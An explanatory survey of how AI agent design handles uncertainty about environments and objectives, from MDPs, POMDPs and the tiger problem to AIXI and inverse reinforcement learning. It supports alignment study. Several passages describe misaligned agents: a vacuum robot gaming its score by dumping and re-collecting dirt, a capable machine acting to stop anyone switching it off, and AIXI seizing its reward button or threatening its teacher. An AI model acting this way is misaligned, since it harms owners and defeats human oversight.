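# Uncertainty about objectives and environments in the design of beneficial AI agents

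## Agents, objectives and two kinds of uncertainty

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. A thermostat is a very simple agent, and a household robot is a more complicated one. Agents usually act under uncertainty, which can be about the environment (what the world is like and what an action will do to it) or the objective (what the people who use the agent want it to bring about). Scholars have studied how to act under uncertainty about the environment since the seventeenth century, and AI researchers began working on the problem seriously in the 1980s. Agents that are uncertain about the objective were first proposed in the late 1990s, and a developed theory of them dates only from 2016. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that such agents could be "provably beneficial", meaning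 that one could prove, under stated assumptions, that people can expect to be no worse off for using them.

### Rational agents and the standard model

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the field's best-known textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the third edition, starts from a performance measure, a score that the designer assigns to the sequence of states the environment goes through. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge the designer built in. Because rationality depends on the expected score rather than the actual one, a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has just fallen off an airliner did nothing irrational.

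The idea of weighing outcomes by their probabilities is much older than computing. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to the theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximise the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money, the usual measure of value, with an inner quantity he called utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put the theory on axioms in 1944. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, for instance) chooses as if maximising expected utility. For an action a with possible outcomes s, that quantity is

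EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, U(s) is its utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes.

AI adopted this as its definition of intelligence. In what Russell calls the standard model, people specify the objective and the machine optimises it. A route planner gets a cost function and a destination, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward for each step. Similarly, control theorists minimise costs and statisticians minimise losses. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell complains that none of these disciplines has much to offer on how to identify people's real purposes.

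Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that before people start a machine, they should make sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just something that resembles it. Russell's abridged quotation omits Wiener's condition that the machine acts so quickly and irreversibly that nobody has the information to intervene before it finishes. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines at any time, but he had no reason to until it was too late. In another example, a machine learns to fight from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine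 may win on points while the country fails to survive.

### A household robot as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually state the standard model as a Markov decision process (MDP). An example adapted from the textbook is a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with two rooms, a kitchen and a study. Its MDP has five parts.

- A set of states. A state records which room the robot is in and whether each room is clean or dirty, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.
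- A set of actions: go to the kitchen, go to the study, suck, or wait.
- Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In one of the *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, the problem set that accompanies the textbook, suction fails to clean a dirty floor 25 per cent of the time.
- A reward function R(s, a, s′), a number for each step. Here the robot earns one point for every room that is clean at the end of the step.
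- A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving an MDP means finding a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ⋯.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot is in a dirty kitchen, the study is clean, and clean rooms stay clean. Once both rooms are clean, the robot earns 2 points a step for ever, which is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Let V be the value of sucking until the kitchen is clean. With probability 0.75, the first attempt cleans the kitchen and the robot collects the full 20. Otherwise it earns one point for the study and faces the same problem a step later. So V = 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (1 + 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 19.7. Waiting for ever is worth only 10. This calculation takes the reward function as given,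 without checking whether one point per clean room is what the owner cares about.

### What the robot may not know

The robot can be uncertain about its environment in several ways. It may not know the present state because it has no sensor in the other room, so designers have it keep a probability for each possible state. It may know the state but be unable to predict the effect of an action, as with the unreliable suction. Or it may not know the rules, as in a new flat where it has yet to learn how often suction fails or where the doors lead. Russell and Norvig use two games to distinguish hidden states from unknown rules. A solitaire player knows the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, while someone trying a new video game may see the entire screen but not know what the buttons do.

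A robot can be uncertain about the objective even when it has no relevant uncertainty about its environment. Suppose a cleaning robot finds sheets of paper spread across the study floor. It knows where every sheet lies and is certain that suction will shred them, but it does not know whether the owner dropped some rubbish or laid out the chapters of a thesis. Better floor sensors will not help, because the missing fact is about the owner.

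Reinforcement learning also takes the objective as given, even though the learner often starts without knowing which states yield reward. It finds out from the designer's reward signal, which arrives at each step. That signal counts as correct by definition, so whether it reflects what anyone wants is outside the problem.

### Learning from evidence

An agent that holds probabilities needs a rule for changing them. The standard one is Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation: after evidence E, the new probability of a hypothesis H is

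P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and assigns a probability of 0.3 to the study being dirty. A cheap camera looking through the doorway flags dirt 90 per cent of the time when the study is dirty and 20 per cent of the time when it is clean. The overall chance of a flag is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so a flag raises the probability of dirt to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. If the camera does not flag dirt, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05.

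Evidence is useful to an agent when it can change a decision. Suppose the trip to the study has a utility of 10 if the room is dirty and −6 if it is clean, because the trip uses battery and makes noise, and staying put has a utility of 0. On the prior alone, the trip has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2, so the robot stays. If it checks the camera first and goes only when it sees a flag, its expected utility is 0.27 × 10 − 0.14 × 6 = 1.86. The value of the information is the gain over staying put, which is also 1.86. If a trip to a clean room had a utility of −0.5 instead, the robot would go whatever the camera showed, so the information would have no value.

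The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A gambler can work out a horse's chances from the name of its jockey, or from the jockey and many other facts. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why the gambler should bet on the better-informed one. Good answered that the gambler expects to do better that way. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note of the 1920s, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

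The proof is short. For each action a and each possible piece of evidence e, define

g(a, e) = Σ P(h) × P(e | h) × U(a, h),

summing over the hypotheses h. An agent that chooses now must pick one action for every e, so it gets the maximum over a of the sum of g(a, e). An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each e, so it gets the sum of the separate maxima. Choosing case by case can never do worse than making one choice for all cases. It does strictly better unless some single action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. In the camera example, g for the trip is 1.86 with a flag and −3.06 without one. The sum is the −1.2 of the uninformed trip, and the freedom to stay home in the second case is where the gain comes from.

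The first of the theorem's several assumptions is that learning is free. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains that this means learning changes only the agent's probabilities, not its options or utilities. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Brian Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

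The theorem also requires the agent to maximise expected utility. Some decision theories put extra weight on the worst case, and Neth points out that agents following them sometimes prefer to avoid free evidence because it might mislead them. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by single probabilities.

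Finally, the agent must be certain that it will update correctly and then act on the result. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner has good reason not to look. Real machines have a more ordinary version of this problem, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical updating mechanism can fail.

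Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to what the agent expects before it looks, so a false flag will still sometimes send the robot to a study that is already clean.

### Why a wrong objective gets worse with capability

None of this helps if the utilities are wrong. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with their vacuum robot. A designer might measure its performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A rational robot can maximise that score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. In the first edition of the textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), the robot carries in a load of dirt every morning.

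The measure does no harm when the robot is weak. If there are four handfuls of dirt on the floor and the robot can only move and suck, the best it can do is collect all four, which leaves the owner with a clean flat and no reason to suspect the scoring. If the robot can also empty its own bin, it can dump the dirt and collect it again. At ten minutes per cycle, it fits 48 cycles into the shift and collects 192 handfuls, and the floor is dirty for much of the day. Both robots have the same objective, but the second can reach more outcomes, so a search over them will find a written score at least as high as before. The outcome may be worse for the owner, because the search ignores the owner's interests.

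Some added abilities, such as stronger suction, help the owner as well as raising the score. Harm comes in situations where the written measure and the owner's wishes differ, and a more capable machine reaches more of these situations, including ones the designer never considered. It may also reach them faster than the owner can react, which was Wiener's condition. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable machine may take pre-emptive steps to prevent anyone from stopping it.

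Russell and Norvig's remedy in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* is to reward what one actually wants, a clean floor, rather than the behaviour one expects to produce it. This is good advice, but they admit that it leaves hard questions open. A robot that does a mediocre job all day can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. The improved measure also doesn't account for the papers in the study. By the fourth edition, they had concluded that the standard model is probably not the right one in the long run, because it assumes that people will supply a fully specified objective.

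The tools for handling uncertainty about objectives already existed. Bayes's rule and Good's proof apply equally to "the study is dirty" and "the owner wants the papers gone". Yet Russell observes that when AI researchers accepted uncertainty about states and effects in the 1980s, they still assumed perfect knowledge of the objective.

Part of the explanation may be that uncertainty about the objective makes no difference as long as nothing can reduce it. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the papers being rubbish, in which case removing them is worth 5, and 0.3 to their being a thesis, in which case removing them is worth −20. The expected value of removing them is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5. If the robot can never get more evidence, it will behave exactly as it would with a fixed objective that values removal at −2.5, so the designer may as well specify that objective. Russell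 notes that this shortcut becomes invalid once the machine can get evidence about what people want. If the owner will be home in an hour and will make her wishes plain, waiting for her is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, because the robot will then remove the papers only if they are rubbish, whereas ignoring them for good is worth 0.

In chess or route-finding, the objective comes with the task, so there is little uncertainty about it. In medicine, one of Russell's examples, the preferences of the patient, the family and the hospital are unknown at the start of each case. Even so, designers modelled uncertainty about the environment decades before they modelled uncertainty about the objective.

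## Uncertainty about the environment enters agent design, 1950s to 2005

Classical planning programs in AI assumed a world without surprises. One of the best known is STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971) wrote at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS represents the world as a collection of logical formulas, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". The user supplies an initial description, a goal formula and a set of operators, each of which changes the description in a fixed way. The program searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the initial description to one in which it can prove the goal.

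Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra pointed out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998) that feedback adds nothing when the starting state is known and every action has exactly one effect. Under these conditions, a robot could carry out a plan with its sensors switched off. They call plans that rely on these assumptions brittle, because one unexpected outcome can ruin every later step. If each of ten steps independently works 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only about 35 per cent of the time.

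### Uncertain effects and uncertain facts

The mathematics for unreliable actions is older than STRIPS and came from outside AI. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied what he called multi-stage decision processes, in which someone makes a series of decisions about a system as its state changes. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) surveyed his approach to these problems. *A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957) analysed the kind of recurrence that arises when deciding when to replace ageing equipment.

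The central idea is that the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. If V(s) is the most an agent can expect to earn from state s onwards, then

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. A computer can solve this equation by starting with any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeating until the numbers settle. The best action in each state is then the one that achieves the maximum.

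Suppose a good machine earns 10 a year and has an even chance of wearing out by the next year. A worn machine earns 1 a year, and replacing it costs 8 and a year's production. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a worn machine is worth 10 if the owner keeps it for ever, but about 31.7 if she always replaces worn machines. A good machine is worth about 44.1 under the replacement policy. The best policy is therefore to replace the machine whenever it is worn. No timetable fixed in advance can match this, because it will sometimes scrap a good machine and sometimes keep a worn one. However, the owner must know whether her machine is worn to follow the policy.

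AI researchers took up uncertain facts in the 1980s. Some designers of rule-based expert systems invented their own arithmetic for combining doubtful conclusions, but Russell writes that probability theory became the dominant tool, largely because of the Bayesian networks that Judea Pearl and others developed. Probability had been hard to use because a full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no facts needs 2²⁰ − 1 numbers, over a million. In a Bayesian network, each fact is a node with arrows from the facts that directly influence it, and the designer specifies only how likely the fact is for each combination of those influences. If no fact has more than three direct influences, 20 × 2³ = 160 numbers are enough. Multiplying the matching entry from each of the 20 nodes gives the probability of any complete state of affairs.

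These networks also handle competing explanations correctly. Suppose a household robot finds the kitchen floor wet, which happens if and only if a pipe has leaked (prior probability 0.02) or someone has spilled a drink (0.1, independently). The chance of a wet floor is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.118, so the wet floor raises the probability of a leak to 0.02 / 0.118, or about 0.17. If the robot then learns that someone spilled a drink, the probability of a leak drops back to 0.02, although nobody has looked at the pipe. Engineers have used these networks to monitor jet engines and support intensive care.

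### Hidden states

An agent can use a Bayesian network to work out what to believe, and an MDP policy to choose what to do when it knows the state. An agent that doesn't know the state has to both form beliefs about it and decide how to act. Kaelbling and her co-authors describe a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. An engineer's usual summary, a best estimate with a margin of error, would be useless here because averaging the two locations would place the robot between those floors, where it almost certainly isn't.

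A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers this case. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces the model to work by Karl Åström in 1965 and Edward Sondik in 1971. It remained mostly a topic in operations research until the 1990s, when Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman introduced it to AI planners in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. Their paper described the existing algorithms as very inefficient.

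A POMDP adds two things to an MDP: a set of possible observations, and the probability P(o | s′, a) of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state. After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b),

with the sum running over the old states s. The sum predicts where the action will have taken the world. The factor in front of it favours states that make the observation likely, and the denominator scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule with an extra step to allow for movement.

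Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the formula with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, which the agent can recognise, and the other three look identical. A move east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. At either end, a move into the wall leaves it where it is. The agent starts by giving each of the three identical squares a probability of one third, then moves east. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of about 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If the agent doesn't see the goal, it rules out the third square and rescales the probabilities to 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, it gives the last square a probability of 0.736, even though that square looks the same as the first two.

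The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its future choices, so the agent can discard the history. A POMDP therefore becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP is hard to solve because there are infinitely many beliefs. Since the states are beliefs, the agent can also have a reason to act just to change its belief.

### The tiger problem

In the standard illustration, also from the 1998 paper, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

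At the start the agent has a belief of 0.5 in each side, so opening a door is worth (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. Suppose it listens and hears a growl on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is now worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5.

The agent is probably right about the tiger, but it should not act yet. If it listens again and hears another growl on the left, its belief becomes

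0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97,

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or +6.7. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

When the agent has only one action left, opening a door is better than listening if the probability p it assigns to the tiger being behind the other door satisfies 10p − 100(1 − p) > −1, which means p > 0.9. With more actions left, the agent must also consider how each one affects its later choices. Kaelbling and her co-authors show that an agent with two actions left should listen first, whatever it believes. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move and the agent would no longer know where it was. Its best last action would then be to listen, even though it would have no chance to use what it heard.

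Over the long run, the best policy is to listen until one side is ahead by two growls. This takes about 2.7 listens on average, so each round earns about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4 points. The agent still opens the tiger's door in about 3 per cent of rounds. If the agent hears correctly only 65 per cent of the time, it should wait until one side is ahead by five.

The agent doesn't need to calculate the value of information separately, because listening is an ordinary action with its own penalty. Many actions both change the world and reveal something about it. In the office example, a robot that drives forward and crashes learns that it was in a dead end.

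Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation. A four-step plan for the tiger problem must specify an action for each possible sequence of growls. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices among three actions, so there are 3¹⁵ ≈ 14.3 million possible plans. Algorithms discard most of these early, but Kaelbling and her co-authors found that even their own algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. With approximations, they got a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states.

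### Unknown rules

The tiger agent is uncertain where the tiger is, but it treats the reliability of its hearing as known. Suppose its designer has written 85 per cent into the model and the true figure is 65. After two agreeing growls the agent will have a belief of 0.97, while the real chance that it is right is 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²), or about 0.78. The policy that is optimal under its model will then have it open the door with an expected value of +6.7 by its own calculation, when the true expected value is about −15.

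Bellman and Kalaba (1960), in *Dynamic programming and adaptive processes*, considered controllers whose knowledge of a process ranges from complete to none, and which can learn from experience as the process unfolds. A Bayesian agent learns by placing a prior over the transition probabilities. The unknown probabilities then behave like a hidden state that never changes, so the agent can use the same methods as in a POMDP.

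Suppose a cleaning robot has eleven stains to remove and one attempt at each. Its old nozzle removes a stain with probability 0.6. It also has a new nozzle that it has never used, and its prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the chance of success on the first try is 0.5. If the robot uses the old nozzle throughout, it can expect to remove 6.6 stains. Suppose it tries the new nozzle once. A success raises the estimated rate to 2/3, and the robot keeps using it. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, and the robot goes back to the old one. The expected total is

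0.5 + 10 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 6.83.

The robot should therefore start with the nozzle that looks worse. With only two stains to clean, trying that nozzle first would remove 1.13 stains on average, compared with 1.2 for the old nozzle, so the robot should use the old one.

This conclusion depends on the prior, and an engineer with a few months of records may not trust any single prior. Robust MDPs replace the prior with a set of models. Iyengar (2002) observes in *Robust dynamic programming* that engineers estimate transition probabilities from limited data and then treat the estimates as exact, even though the resulting policies can be very sensitive to errors. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui independently studied the same problem and applied their work to aircraft routing. Both papers appeared in journals in 2005.

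In this approach, each state and action has a set 𝒫(s, a) of transition distributions that the data do not rule out. The agent evaluates each action by the worst of these and picks the action whose worst case is best:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The designer can build the sets from statistical confidence regions, so a higher confidence level gives larger sets and a more cautious policy. For the sets Iyengar studies, solving the robust problem takes only modestly more computation than solving the ordinary one.

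The equation is valid only if the sets have a property called rectangularity. If an adversary picks the transition probabilities to hurt the agent, rectangularity means that its picks now don't limit its picks later. Iyengar acknowledges that this assumption is not always appropriate, and the cleaning robot is an example. Suppose the new nozzle's success rate could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. A robust planner treats it as 0.3 and uses the old nozzle. Even if the new nozzle worked once, the planner would still assume 0.3 for the next attempt, because the adversary could still pick it, so the planner has no reason to experiment. If the true model is in the set, the robust agent is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as it planned for, but it misses what the Bayesian agent could have learned by trying the new nozzle.

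### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that starts out uncertain about nearly everything, whereas the cleaning robot was uncertain about one number. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) compares AIXI's treatment of the whole unknown environment to a Bayesian gambler's treatment of the unknown odds of a slot machine.

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and it has a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating what it receives. A program q of length ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a version of Ockham's razor that Ray Solomonoff had introduced in the 1960s for predicting sequences. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*,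 gives the whole choice rule in one line:

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ over oₖrₖ … max over aₘ of Σ over oₘrₘ of [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q that would output exactly o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ if given the actions a₁ … aₘ.

AIXI discards every program that does not reproduce its experience so far. It uses the remaining programs, weighted by simplicity, to predict the observations and rewards that would follow each possible action. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing this way until the end of its life. The maxima and sums in the formula alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next.

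Suppose only two programs are left, of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. On its last cycle, it can press a green button, which gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, or a red button, which gives a reward of 6 if the longer program is right. Either button gives nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for green and 1.2 for red, so AIXI presses red, even though it assigns the longer program a lower probability.

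AIXI cannot be built because no algorithm can compute its choices exactly in finite time. Hutter's time-limited variant still needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per cycle to consider programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps. Researchers have built rough approximations of AIXI, including one that by 2011 had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

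Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI could not guarantee success in every environment. Hutter describes two possible worlds in which the first action leads permanently either to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to hell, with a reward of 0. The worlds differ only in which action leads where. Any agent that has to choose without knowing which world it is in will go to hell in one of them, and it will discover the mistake too late to correct it. Researchers later worked on safe learning in poorly known environments to protect agents from such irreversible mistakes.

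### Where the objective comes from

None of these designs allows for uncertainty about the objective. The user of STRIPS supplies the goal. Kaelbling and her co-authors define planning as finding the best behaviour given a correct model of the world and a reward structure. Iyengar lets the transition probabilities vary over a set but notes that one can treat the reward as certain without loss of generality. This is true when the reward varies by chance, because the random element can be included in the next state, but it does not cover cases where the designer has written down the wrong reward function.

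In the tiger problem, the agent's caution protects its owner only if she agrees that meeting the tiger is bad. If she is a zookeeper who wants the tiger let out into its enclosure, the agent will still listen until it is 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, then open the other door. Hearing more growls will make it more likely to open the door she doesn't want. A designer could have made the owner's wishes part of the hidden state, since the reward can depend on any feature of the state. The agent would then also need observations related to those wishes, such as what the owner says or does, but growls are the only observations in the 1998 paper's model.

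When an agent plans over beliefs instead of states, its expected reward for an action is Σ b(s) R(s, a), so it seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and her co-authors argue that the agent cannot raise its expected reward by deceiving itself, because it updates its beliefs using a correct model. Their argument assumes that the designer specified both the model and the reward correctly.

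Hutter comes closest to acknowledging the problem. He writes in the 2003 paper that, except in special cases, "we know neither the utility function nor the environment" in advance, and he offers AIXI as a solution to both problems. To deal with the unknown utility function, he has the reward come from outside the agent. He separates the reward from the other observations because people will be part of the agent's environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Like other reinforcement learners, AIXI can therefore learn what earns reward as it acts, in this case from a human teacher.

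AIXI learns how to get the reward signal. Suppose a teacher presses a reward button whenever a robot running AIXI cleans a room. The robot's experience fits both a program in which clean rooms produce reward and one in which the button does. AIXI gives weight to both and may look for ways to tell them apart, much as the tiger agent listens at the doors. If it finds that the button produces the reward, it has no reason to clean except to get someone to press the button. Later proposals tried to avoid this by replacing AIXI's reward signal with a utility function or a learned estimate of what people value.

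By 2012 Hutter was listing such possibilities as open questions. He thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward system, as people do when they take drugs, because this would lead to an early death and little long-run reward. He also asked whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. The choice rule gives it no reason to avoid this, since a reward the teacher gives under threat adds as much to the total as one the robot earns by cleaning.

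## Unknown preferences in decision theory and machine learning, 1967 to 2014

The robot that found papers on the study floor could replace its two possible objectives with their average, as long as it had no way to learn more. A short proof extends this result to any set of reward functions. Between 1967 and 2014, economists, statisticians and computer scientists studied several situations in which averaging fails because the agent can learn what someone wants.

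### The averaging argument

Suppose an agent assigns a probability P(R) to each candidate reward function R. Let V(π, R) be the expected discounted reward from following policy π if R is the right one. Assume that the right reward function has no influence on how the world changes or on what the agent observes. Each possible history h, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then has the same probability P(h | π) whichever R is right. The expected value of the policy is therefore

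Σ P(R) × V(π, R) = Σ P(h | π) × [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + γ²R̄(s₂) + ⋯] = V(π, R̄).

The first sum runs over reward functions and the second over histories, and R̄(s) = Σ P(R) × R(s) is the average reward in state s. The proof only changes the order of the sums. Every policy has the same expected value under R̄ as under P(R), so the policy that is best for R̄ is also best for the uncertain agent.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for a robot that has finished watching an expert and must now act alone. To find the policy with the smallest expected loss over all the reward functions the expert might have, the robot can plan for the mean reward function, which avoids a calculation that had seemed difficult.

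Suppose an agent can take an action worth either +10 or −6 to its owner, with equal odds, while doing nothing is worth 0. The mean is 2, so an agent that can't learn more should act. If it can ask the owner first, and asking doesn't change these values, it will act only when she says yes, and it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The proof no longer applies, because her answer depends on which reward function is right.

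If the designer had already replaced the two possibilities with their average, the agent would have no reason to ask. Under its objective, the action would be worth 2 whatever the owner said, so it would act at once and give up the other 3 points. Russell says the main difference between the standard model and his own proposal is that in his, information about preferences keeps flowing from people to the machine while it runs.

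### Other people's preferences, and one's own

Averaging also fails when the unknown preferences belong to someone who acts on them. The economist John Harsanyi showed how to reason about such cases in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, a three-part article of 1967 and 1968. Game theorists had mostly assumed that every player knows what the others want. Without that assumption, a player needs beliefs about her rival's preferences, about the rival's beliefs about her own preferences, and so on without end.

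Harsanyi's solution was to give each player a type, which determines her preferences and her beliefs about the other players. The game starts with a random draw of types from a probability distribution that every player knows, and each player sees only her own type. The draw acts as a hidden first move in an otherwise ordinary game, in which each player can maximise her expected payoff given her type.

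Suppose a seller has a lamp he doesn't want, and the buyer values it at either 10 or 4, with equal probability. If he asks for 10 he sells it half the time and expects 5, and if he asks for 4 he always gets 4, so he should ask for 10. A seller who imagined an average buyer, one who values the lamp at 7, would ask for 7 and expect to get it. In fact he would sell only to the keener type, and his true expectation would be 3.5. (The assistance game of 2016 uses Harsanyi's device, with the human's reward function as her type.)

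Harsanyi's players know their own preferences. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot dropped that assumption as well. In their theory of adaptive utility, a person's utility function contains quantities she is unsure of, and she updates her beliefs about them when an experience turns out better or worse than she expected.

Suppose a diner can order a familiar dish worth 6 to her or a new one that she thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If she will eat at the restaurant only once, the averaging argument applies and she should order the familiar dish, since the new one is worth 5 on average. If she will eat there twice, she should try the new dish first. If she likes it, she will order it again for a total of 20, and if not, she will go back to the familiar dish for a total of 6. The average is 13, compared with 12 for ordering the familiar dish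 twice.

This makes her preferences harder to infer from her behaviour. An observer who assumes she knows what she likes will conclude from her first order that she prefers the new dish, when she ordered it to find out whether she likes it.

### Choosing which question to ask

A machine that advises people can ask them what they want, but working out a person's full utility function may take hundreds of questions. Around 2000, Urszula Chajewska and Daphne Koller, computer scientists at Stanford, proposed treating a person's utilities as random variables, like any other unknown fact about that person. They estimated the probabilities from a database of other people's utilities. One of their test cases was prenatal diagnosis, where the best test depends on how a woman rates outcomes such as a miscarriage.

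With Ronald Parr, they then used the value of information to choose the questions. At each step, their program asks the question expected to improve the decision most. It stops once the expected loss from acting on the information it has falls below a set threshold.

Suppose a patient must choose between surgery and a drug. Utility is measured from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for perfect health. The doctor knows that surgery has a utility of 65 for the patient. The drug has a lasting side effect, and life with it may have a utility of 30, 50, 70 or 90 for the patient, each equally likely. The drug's average utility is 60, so the doctor would recommend surgery.

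The doctor can ask the patient whether she would swap life with the side effect for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of perfect health and a 40 per cent chance of the worst outcome. The gamble has a utility of 60, so if the patient refuses it, life on the drug must have a utility of 70 or 90, and the doctor recommends the drug, with an expected utility of 80. If she accepts, the doctor recommends surgery, with an expected utility of 65. The average of the two is 72.5, so asking the question raises expected utility by 7.5. The same question would raise it by only 6.25 with an 80 per cent chance of perfect health, and by 3.75 with a 40 per cent chance.

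The doctor should stop asking questions after the 60 per cent one. She still doesn't know whether the side effect rates 70 or 90, but no further answer could change her recommendation.

Choosing questions one at a time can miss a pair that is useful only together, because neither question looks worth asking alone. In 2002 Craig Boutilier, of the University of Toronto, formulated the whole interview as a POMDP. The hidden state is the person's utility function, questions are actions that take time and effort, and a recommendation ends the interview. This is close to the tiger problem, except that the patient's wishes are hidden instead of the tiger's location.

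These methods depend on people giving meaningful answers to questions about imaginary gambles, which many find difficult. Someone must also first list the outcomes that matter.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Another way to learn what someone wants is to watch what she does. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) named this problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with rewards and produces behaviour. As Ramachandran and Amir restate Russell's definition, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of the environment.

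Researchers in control theory and economics had already studied related problems. The engineer Rudolf Kalman had asked how to recover the objective of a simple control system from its behaviour. Russell's abstract cites work by economists, including Thomas Sargent's 1978 estimates of firms' demand for labour and John Rust's paper on whether people obey Bellman's principle.

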